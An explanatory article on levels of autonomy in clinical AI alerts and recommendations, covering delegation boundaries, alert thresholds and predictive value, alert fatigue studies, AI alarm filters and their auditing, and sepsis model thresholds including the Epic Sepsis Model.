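# Autonomy in AI Clinical Alerts and Recommendations

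## What autonomy means for alerts and recommendations

Clinical decision support is software that gives patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations to guide care. The oldest kind runs on if-then rules that experts wrote by hand. For example, a warning appears if a doctor orders a drug that clashes with one the patient already takes. Machine-learning models came later and added risk scores, such as the chance that a patient on a ward will get dangerously worse. Dinc and Ardic point out in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) that these systems often stopped at warnings and recommendations. Newer systems can also search the record, write to patients, prepare orders and, in a few places, carry them out.

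An alert is a message that a rule or model sends when a patient may need attention. A recommendation names a diagnosis, treatment or next step for a particular patient. A system is advisory if its output changes care only when a person decides to act on it. It is autonomous if its diagnosis or action takes effect without a clinician approving that case. Many degrees of autonomy lie between software that displays a number and software that runs a treatment, and a single test result can illustrate them.

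### One reading, five arrangements

A man who had a clot in a leg vein last year takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. His doctors follow his international normalized ratio (INR), a blood test of how slowly his blood clots, and want it between 2 and 3. Today it is 4.2, which raises his risk of bleeding. He started an antibiotic last week, and some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect.

What happens next depends on how the clinic sets up its software. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts the possibilities into five levels, A0 to A4. The details of the warfarin case below are illustrative, and a real clinic would choose its own figures.

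At A0, informational support, the record shows the INR of 4.2 beside the patient's earlier results and the date the antibiotic began, and the clinician works out what that means. At A1, advisory decision support, the clinician also receives a message that the INR is high and the antibiotic is the probable cause, with a suggestion to consider skipping a dose and retesting within the week. The clinician still has to write the order.

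At A2, human-confirmed execution, the system has already drafted an order when the clinician opens the record. The order would withhold tonight's tablet, cut the weekly dose by 10% and book a test for Friday, but it doesn't take effect until she signs it.

At A3, bounded delegated action, the system changes the dose and sends the patient the new schedule. Its operating limits define which patients it may act on, what actions it may take, and under what conditions. For example, they might allow dose changes of up to 10% for patients with an INR below 4.5 and no sign of bleeding. If a case falls outside these limits, the system escalates it, handing it to a clinician.

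At A4, adaptive autonomous management, it becomes hard to identify a single decision. The system manages the man's warfarin for months. It picks the test dates, follows up on the ones he misses, adjusts the dose and revises the plan as his health changes.

Little in use today resembles A4. The closest plans include ADVOCATE, a US government programme for agents that would help heart patients directly. PYMNTS's *Federal Healthcare Agencies Prepare for Agentic AI* describes the programme's aim as a path to authorised, autonomous, patient-facing systems in high-risk care. Liu and Liu do not treat the top of the scale as the goal, and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks. Their scheme is still a proposal, and they say independent studies need to check whether different people would assign the same system the same level.

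### The two boundaries

One of the two most important steps between levels is from A1 to A2, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary. From A2 on, the system prepares executable actions, and a person must give explicit, informed authorization in each case before the action goes out.

The clinician has the same formal authority at A2 as at A1, but she no longer has to write the order herself, which required her to think about the dose. She can sign a finished order in a second, and a wrong dose then goes through unless she notices it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, suggest that she will sometimes miss it.

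The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, where case-by-case approval ends. Somebody approved the warfarin protocol in advance, but nobody approves this man's dose before he takes it. Other writers draw the line in the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise puts its critical transition where advice becomes delegated execution.

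The boundary is only as firm as the approval that defines it. A draft law that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted in November 2026 tries to pin this down. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports, the draft requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific individual before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Five things do not count as meaningful review:

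- spot checks, in which someone reads only some of the outputs;
- a look back once the patient already has the result;
- a sign-off that the software worked or that the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more;
- an opt-out, where silence from the clinician lets the output through;
- a reading by someone too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to judge each case.

The last item applies most widely. Suppose one nurse signs 400 dose changes in a morning. The clinic's documents would list the software as A2, but in practice it has become A3, possibly without anyone deciding that it should.

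Opt-out arrangements cause a different confusion, because people use the word "autonomous" for systems on both sides of the delegation boundary. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the codes US doctors use to report their services. Its *CPT Appendix S* divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a physician must accept or reject it, so the system is advisory in the sense above. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel an impending action. At Level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. Under the Utah draft, a chance to cancel is not a review, so Levels II and III would both fall beyond the delegation boundary.

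### Why the level belongs to a task

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action together, within the workflow where a clinic uses them, so a product as a whole has no single level. The same warfarin software might display trends for hospital inpatients (A0), draft dose changes for outpatients (A2) and send blood test reminders without approval (A3).

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) illustrates differences in autonomy with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. Such a model can log scores that no clinician sees, or send an alert that a clinician reviews before doing anything. It can also start outreach or triage by itself while staff check flagged or sampled cases afterwards, or routinely trigger a predefined low-risk action. The same mathematics could underlie all four uses, which differ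 in who sees the score and whether they see it before or after an action affects the patient.

Classifying a system therefore requires reading the protocol. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took this approach in an analysis of 8,532 registered studies. When a clinician kept authority over the action, the classification depended on whether the protocol specified a mandatory human review. The closed-loop level required evidence that outputs directly changed something like an infusion rate or ventilator setting, with no person authorizing each adjustment.

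*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes two advisory workflows: a sequential one, in which the clinician forms a view before seeing the AI's output, and a concurrent one, in which she sees it from the start. Both are A1, but only a clinician in the sequential workflow has her own opinion to compare with the AI's.

Evidence gathered at one level of autonomy does not carry over to the next. Running a model silently can show that its scores are accurate in a particular hospital, but Poursoltan and colleagues stress that it cannot show that acting on those scores helps patients, because the action changes the outcomes. If alerts prevent some of the crises the model predicts, the model will look less accurate.

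### In, on and out of the loop

A more common set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene or review afterwards. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody reviews the case. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) defines the three terms in much the same way.

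A1 and A2 keep a human in the loop, while A3 usually has a human on the loop. A4 may have a human on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is monitoring the system. The distinction hardly applies at A0, because the person makes all the decisions.

These terms are less precise than they sound. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and argues that a clinician checking outputs is a weak safeguard by itself. AMIA wants people involved in designing a tool, deciding whether to deploy it, and monitoring it later, as well as at the bedside. "Out of the loop" can also mislead, because staff still resolve the cases that the system escalates in the fully automated arrangements Poursoltan and colleagues describe. Poursoltan and colleagues want hospitals to measure how much work that leaves.

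Supervision by a human on the loop is useful only if it is timely. If a nurse checks Monday's warfarin changes on Friday, the patient has already taken the new dose for several days. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore ask whether reviewers find errors while they can still be corrected.

### Two thresholds

Designers of these systems set two thresholds. The alert threshold is the risk score or measurement above which the system sends an alert, such as an INR of 3.5. The review threshold is the rule for which cases, or how many, a person must check. For the warfarin system at A3, this rule might require review of every INR above 4.5, every patient who reports bleeding, and a random one in ten of the remaining dose changes.

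The distinction makes little difference at A1, because every alert goes to a person anyway. Past the delegation boundary, a clinic can change either of the two without changing the other. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a 2026 roadmap for kidney care, calls for explicit rules on which actions run automatically, which need confirmation and which require escalation, with stricter rules where an error would do more harm. Some models can contribute to these rules by returning "I don't know" for a patient unlike those in their training data.

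Choosing the alert threshold means trading two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Neither is what a clinician wants to know when an alert appears. She wants the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, and that depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people the system watches:

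positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity watches 10,000 people.

| | 1% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| People without the condition | 9,900 | 9,000 |
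| False alerts | 495 | 450 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 67% |

The system has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns. At 1% prevalence, healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a 5% error rate among the healthy produces far more false alerts than the 90 true ones. A hospital that tests a model in intensive care and then uses it in general wards, where the condition is rarer, should expect a larger share of its alerts to be wrong even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

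Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more sick patients. If a stricter setting raised specificity to 99% but lowered sensitivity to 70%, false alerts at 1% prevalence would fall from 495 to 99, and 41% of alerts would be correct. The system would then miss 30 of the 100 sick patients instead of 10. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend estimating alert volume during silent running, before clinicians see the alerts.

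The same arithmetic matters when interpreting the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following. At 1% prevalence, clinicians with perfect judgement would override 85% of the original system's alerts. A high override rate is therefore weak evidence that clinicians are ignoring good advice. It may still accompany alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after receiving many that need no action.

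### What an error does at each level

Suppose the 495 false alerts occur at different levels of autonomy, and each one, if followed, leads to a treatment the patient does not need.

At A1, the 495 false alerts take up more than 16 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes each, and the interruptions may do more harm by making clinicians respond less well to the 90 true alerts. At A2, 495 wrong orders wait for a signature. If clinicians catch nine in ten, about 50 patients get the wrong treatment. At A3, all 495 patients get the wrong treatment, except where the operating limits stop the system. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of cases afterwards will find about 50 of the errors and leave about 445 undiscovered.

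The number of missed patients stays at 10 throughout. Clinicians who still look at every patient's results may spot what the software missed, but if they have stopped looking because the system handles these cases, a miss can last much longer.

How much a wrong action matters also depends on what the action is, which is why the US Food and Drug Administration has floated a framework with two axes, what the software does and the consequences of a wrong output (FDA Law Blog, *Regulating a Moving Target*). For AI that acts physically, such as surgical or patient-lifting robots, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, would tie permission to how recoverable the likely failures are. They ask whether someone can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are limited. These criteria also work for software.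 An unnecessary blood test meets them easily, while a wrong warfarin dose meets them only if someone notices in time.

At A4, counting false alerts no longer measures the danger. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a patient with stable INR results who is travelling when his next test falls due. Under a protocol that a clinician approved, the agent postpones the test briefly, continues the usual dose, reports that the last INR was in range and closes the completed task. Each step is defensible, so checking each output separately would find no error. But closing the task may delete the only reminder about the postponed test, leaving nobody responsible for it.

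Task completion is a poor measure of safety here. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, a benchmark on which systems completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored 32% to 88% on triage quality. They propose keeping a test on a list of open obligations until a clinician has reviewed a result that belongs to the right patient. If the deadline approaches and no test is arranged, the agent would lose permission to postpone again or change the dose, and a clinician would take over. The agent could still contact the patient.

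Nobody has yet tried this design on patients. Liu and Liu acknowledge that it could escalate too often and interrupt clinicians more, which would recreate at A4 the problem that false alerts cause at A1.

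## How drug warnings and bedside alarms produce alert fatigue

Hospitals have measured the effects of false alerts most thoroughly in two advisory systems, prescribing software and patient monitors. Clinicians dismiss most of the software's drug warnings, and most monitor alarms need no response.

### What sets them off

Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's record and a database of rules. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, a 2024 review, lists rules for doses, allergies, duplicate treatments and drug interactions, among others. A warning can be pharmacologically correct but not useful for a particular patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of candesartan and spironolactone, which together can raise potassium to dangerous levels. A warning about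 this pair is little help to a doctor whose patient has normal potassium.

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen stays outside its limits for a few seconds. It also runs an algorithm that looks for dangerous rhythms in the electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal, and it reports technical faults such as a loose electrode. Alarms for a stopped heart continue until someone silences them. Drew, Harris and colleagues note in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014) that a patient brushing his teeth can set one off.

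Manufacturers purposely set monitor alarms to low specificity, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. A missed cardiac arrest can kill within minutes, while a false alarm only sends a nurse on a short walk. Drug databases have a similar incentive to warn too often, because an omitted interaction that later harms someone looks much worse than a hundred needless warnings. Each setting is defensible alone, but dozens may apply to one patient at once.

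### How many alerts, and how many overrides

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm on 77 intensive care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days in 2013. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 187 per bed per day were audible, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms warning of serious rhythm problems and judged 88.8% false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

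Better sensors would fix only part of this problem, because many accurate alarms require no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the general ward, 39% of alarms about a patient's condition were valid, meaning the monitor had read the patient correctly, but only 1% required action. In intensive care, 76% were valid and 13% required action.

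Studies of drug warnings usually measure the override rate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, reports rates from 46% to 96%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 interaction warnings for inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 92.2% of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a lower rate, 60% of 24,849 warnings, in Harvard-affiliated primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings.

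Clinicians override allergy warnings most often. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that they overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such warnings from 2023, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

### Bad warnings or inattentive doctors?

The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians were right to override alerts, so reviewers have to check patients' records. Across the 23 studies in the systematic review, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In the Harvard practices, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 26 put them at risk of heart damage. Typical clinicians may make better override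 decisions than this group.

Bauer and colleagues assessed the warnings themselves. At Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, pharmacists checked 647 warnings, nearly all of which the software had graded severe. The content was correct in 83% of them, but only 105 (16%) mattered for the patient concerned, so a doctor who judged every warning correctly would have dismissed about 84%.

If warnings in Medina were as useful as those in Erlangen, an override rate of 92% would be only eight points above the ideal, but clinicians would still be overriding half of the warnings that mattered. The hospitals differ, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows that an override rate that looks mostly justified can hide a serious lapse.

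Physicians who override a warning may also still follow its advice. The most common reason the Medina physicians gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%). If they did, the warning worked even though it was logged as overridden.

### Overload, distrust and repetition

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for alert fatigue, and each suggests a different remedy. If clinicians have too many messages to sort through, hospitals should cut the total. If clinicians have learned that a particular alarm is usually wrong, its accuracy matters more than the number of alerts. If clinicians stop noticing any alert they see often, changing its appearance might help.

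Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested these ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. The number of patients they saw made no difference, so the burden seems to come from the messages and not from a full schedule. However, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of the reminders, which is hard to explain by overload.

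Evidence that doctors accept alerts less as they get used to them is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no decline in acceptance over time. But in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues also found that acceptance was 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March probably has the same reason in June, so they treat repeats as a proxy for uninformative alerts. The lower acceptance therefore fits distrust of the alerts at least as well as boredom with them.

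Psychology experiments directly support distrust as a cause of alert fatigue, since people quickly learn to ignore alarms that are often false. The hospital evidence is weaker. In Bonafide's video recordings, nurses responded more slowly to patients whose monitors had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how sick the patients were.

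In a larger study from the same hospital, however, some of what looked like fatigue was skilled triage. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, puts the average response at more than 10 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm and 10.4 minutes otherwise. None of the 100 patients was in danger from a delay, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' "intuition was correct." Response times also grew by 15% with every hour of a shift, which skill explains less well.

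Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, cites research in which clinicians who received more AI alerts reported heavier workloads and more emotional exhaustion, even though the predictions were better. Warnings from sepsis models and language models now add to this load. But some clinicians ignore alerts without feeling tired. One hospital interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said staff didn't rely on the record system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved."

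### Harm from missed alarms

Drew and colleagues recount the best-known case, from 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before his heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) reports that in 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, linked poor alarm management to patient deaths. The commission made alarm safety a national goal the following year.

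Incident reports like these show that alarm fatigue can kill, but not how often it does. None of the 100 children were harmed, but that result is statistically compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 3%.

Researchers know even less about what drug warnings do for patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviews 13 randomized trials, ten of which reported nothing about patient outcomes. Eight of the 13 showed better prescribing, and researchers stopped one early because of unintended consequences. A larger share of before-and-after studies, about 89%, reported better prescribing, but other changes over the same period could explain the improvement.

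### Fewer, later or louder alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove warnings of little value. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive care patients in which doctors saw warnings only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12% to 14% fewer of those combinations. This is better evidence than a fall in alert counts because it measures what patients were given. But only five of the nine units had interaction warnings beforehand, so the result combines the effects of removing poor warnings and introducing good ones.

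Pruning also has limits. Erlangen had switched off 12 of its software's 19 types of check and made three more available only on request, but the typical patient still had nine warnings. Hospital politics also hinders pruning. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians wanted alerts to change care, while administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. A warning that everyone dismisses can therefore keep meeting the administrators' standard.

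Severity tiers keep the warnings but make some more forceful than others. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), 96.9% of mandatory-level alerts led to an intercepted prescription, compared with 54.2% of warning-level alerts and 0.99% of reminder-level alerts (517 of 52,146). Some of the gap may reflect the kinds of error in each tier, but putting a problem in the lowest tier evidently has nearly the same effect as turning its alert off.

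Interrupting the clinician works, at least for a well-chosen alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025) is a randomized trial comparing two ways to tell doctors that a model had flagged a patient as at risk. Doctors who got an interrupting alert decided to screen 18 times as often as those who got a passive display. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), a clinic system ran a sinusitis alert silently before letting it interrupt clinicians. Optimal prescribing rose from 7% to 30%, and the median clinician took seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. Such results give every department a reason to make its own alert interruptive, but the advantage will probably shrink if they all do.

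Monitors can also wait before sounding an alarm. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of those, but staff would have learned about every longer episode half a minute late. *From perception to response* (2026) describes a wearable ward monitor that waits at least 14 minutes, which might suit slow deterioration but would be useless for a cardiac arrest. It still produced 4.5 alerts per patient per day. Of 972 alerts, 878 were technical, and reviewers could confirm only 33 of the remaining 94 as true. A delay helps with brief fluctuations but not with lasting faults such as a disconnected sensor.

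### Filters that hide alerts

One option is to replace the rules with machine learning, which can be more selective. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, a system called MedAware generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old rule-based software and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes." If the second figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, the total number of changes fell by more than 90%. Doctors received far fewer unhelpful alerts, but they may also have lost some useful ones.

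The other option is to keep the original detector and have a model screen its output. Some heart patients have a small recorder under the skin that sends suspicious rhythms to a clinic. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI re-examines two types of episode and hides those it classifies as false. In validation tests, it removed 88.2% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and kept 99.2% of true ones. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) compared 19,320 patients with different recorders and estimated that a clinic with 600 patients would handle 2,110 nonactionable alerts a year with the filter, against 5,078 without it. Medtronic paid the publication fee and employs two of the researchers. The study counted only alerts that reached the clinic's monitoring service and were then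 dismissed by technicians, so it could not detect true alerts that the filter had hidden.

Biotronik, a competitor, uses AI to label doubtful episodes but leaves them visible, so a person still decides whether to ignore each one. Hiding an alert delegates that decision to the software. The filter that hides alerts is therefore autonomous in this narrow task, even though it doesn't treat patients and the rest of the system remains advisory.

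Fixed thresholds and learned filters both hide things, but a nurse can know a threshold and change it for a particular patient. If a monitor's upper limit is 130 beats per minute, for example, it doesn't sound at 129. A learned filter makes a new judgement about each event that another detector has flagged, usually on grounds she can't see. The line between filtering alerts and altering the record can also blur. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) places it at the point where software may write to the allergy field, for example by suggesting a downgrade of a penicillin allergy after the patient has tolerated a related drug.

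### Limiting and auditing what a filter hides

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, try to limit the risk of suppressing genuine alarms before a filter goes into use. Their system keeps a ventricular tachycardia alarm, suppresses it, or defers it for human review. They test many possible cutoffs for suppression on alarms that experts have already labelled true or false. For each cutoff, they count the genuine alarms among those suppressed and calculate a cautious upper bound on the underlying share. They keep only cutoffs whose bound is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and pick the one that suppresses the most false alarms. The bound becomes more cautious as they test more cutoffs, because each additional test raises the chance that one will look safe by luck.

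On a test set of 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine, the filter suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% (about two) of the genuine ones. Nobody has yet tested it at the bedside.

The 5% limit applies to the share of *suppressed alarms* that are genuine, but a nurse would want to know the share of *genuine alarms* that the filter suppresses. In a larger internal test, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of genuine alarms suppressed from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, or from 2% to 16%. The limit is also an average over all patients. When the monitor had no usable pulse waveform, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when every signal was present. A hospital could choose not to suppress alarms in patients with a missing signal. Syed and Yasaei see little downside to this because such cases are rare.

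Auditing a filter once it is running requires a record of the alerts it hid. The sinusitis project shows that this is feasible, since its software logged 3,137 alerts that no clinician saw. Reviewers can then check a random sample of suppressed alerts against the patients' charts. If they find no genuine alert among 300, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of all suppressed alerts were genuine. They should sample patients with missing signals separately, because an overall average will hide the worst results.

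The sample has to include episodes removed at every stage of filtering. At Octagos Health, the monitoring company whose data Katapadi and colleagues used, an independent heart specialist reviews up to 15% of transmissions at random. That checks the company's own dismissals, but episodes that Medtronic's filter had already removed would apparently never be sampled.

Auditors also need a better standard than clinicians' past clicks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) proposes, among other remedies, filters that learn from each prescriber's responses. In the allergy data above, clinicians overrode 98.5% of warnings about life-threatening reactions. A filter trained on that data could learn to hide nearly all of those warnings, and it would score almost perfectly when checked against the same clicks.

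## Setting the threshold for sepsis alerts

Before a hospital can filter alerts or audit the filter, someone has to decide how much risk justifies an alert. Sepsis models are useful for examining that decision because many hospitals use them and researchers have tested them repeatedly.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), and survival depends heavily on early treatment. But the early signs are vague, and Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor at Michigan, says it can be very hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care. Hospitals already record the vital signs and blood tests that might give an earlier warning, so sepsis is an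 obvious target for prediction.

To build a model, developers take old patient records, mark which patients developed sepsis and when, and fit a formula that links the earlier data to the later outcome. The simplest formulas multiply each measurement, such as pulse or white cell count, by a weight and add the results. The finished model then runs on live records. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

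### What a missed case is worth

Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis, F the cost of a false alert and M the cost of a missed case. Staying silent costs M if the patient has sepsis, so its expected cost is p × M. Alerting costs F if the patient doesn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. An alert is worthwhile when silence would cost more:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F ÷ (F + M)

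If one missed case of sepsis is as bad as 19 false alerts, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. If it is only as bad as four false alerts, the threshold is 20%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the relative harms from a chosen threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital committee that can't agree on how bad a missed sepsis case is could instead ask how many patients its nurses should be willing to check to find one. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 5%.

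The same reasoning gives a way to compare settings, called net benefit. It counts true alerts and subtracts false ones at the exchange rate the threshold implies, with n the number of patients and t the threshold probability:

net benefit = (true alerts ÷ n) − (false alerts ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The earlier system monitored 10,000 people at 1% prevalence. Its looser setting produced 90 true and 495 false alerts, and its stricter setting produced 70 and 99. A 5% threshold treats a missed case as being as bad as 19 false alerts, so the net benefit per 10,000 people is 90 − 495/19 = 63.9 for the looser setting and 70 − 99/19 = 64.8 for the stricter one. These are nearly equal because the stricter setting avoids 396 false alerts but misses 20 more cases, or 19.8 false alerts avoided per additional miss. If a miss were as bad as 30 false alerts, the looser setting would clearly have the higher net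 benefit.

The score has to be a real probability, so that 5% of patients with a score of 5% have sepsis. M also has to include only harm that an alert could have prevented. If a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, a correct alert interrupts the doctor without preventing harm.

### When staff cannot keep up

The formula treats F, the harm from a false alert, as fixed, but F grows once there are more alerts than staff can handle. Suppose a false alert does 1 unit of harm, a missed case does 19, and one alert in five is correct. Visiting an average alerted patient then has a net benefit of 0.2 × 19 − 0.8 × 1 = 3 units. Once the response team has no time to spare, each extra alert displaces one of those visits. A false alert then does 1 + 3 = 4 units of harm, and a true one has a net benefit of only 19 − 3 = 16, so the threshold becomes 4 ÷ (4 + 16), or 20%.

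The threshold has risen to the average risk of the patients the team already sees, because visiting someone with a 10% risk is a mistake if it means skipping someone with a 20% risk. The calculation assumes that the team picks among alerts at random. A team that went to the highest scores first would lose less. Alert fatigue increases F further.

People act on only some alerts, and some patients get care without one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how both affect the threshold, using an example of 100 people whose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each has a 10% chance of requesting care if not flagged and a 60% chance if flagged. Flagging the 40 at highest risk produces 30 requests on average. If the service has room for 40 people, it should flag 60 to bring the average up to 40. If it has room for only 10, it should flag 30, because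 flagging more would let lower-risk people take places from higher-risk ones.

In this example, flagging too few people does more harm than flagging too many. With room for 40, flagging 60 people instead of 40 raises the expected number of people in need who get care from 21 to 26. With room for 10, flagging 30 instead of 40 raises it only from 7.0 to 7.1. The choice of threshold appeared to matter more in a simulation that Chan and colleagues based on sepsis data from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In that simulation, commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less than the best threshold.

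Their simulation also shows that AUC, the measure researchers mostly use to compare models, can favor the worse one. AUC is the chance that a model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A model with an AUC of 0.806 did up to 22.8% better than one with 0.826, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones no hospital would use. A hospital can check for such problems before launch with the formulas in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023), which recalculate net benefit under a fixed limit, such as three free intensive care beds.

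### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported on its performance in 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63, and the researchers used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

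About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, which is above a 5% threshold. However, only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients (2.6%) had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so about 37 alerts were false or redundant for each one that could have helped. If redundant alerts do as much harm as false ones, a hospital that considers one miss as bad as 19 false alerts would have been better off without the model at that setting.

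Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the university's researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

A second Michigan study, published in 2024 and covering 77,000 patients, explained more of the gap. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model therefore looked accurate mainly when its scores came too late to be useful. The researchers suspect that it was picking up signs that doctors were already concerned about sepsis, such as tests and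 antibiotics.

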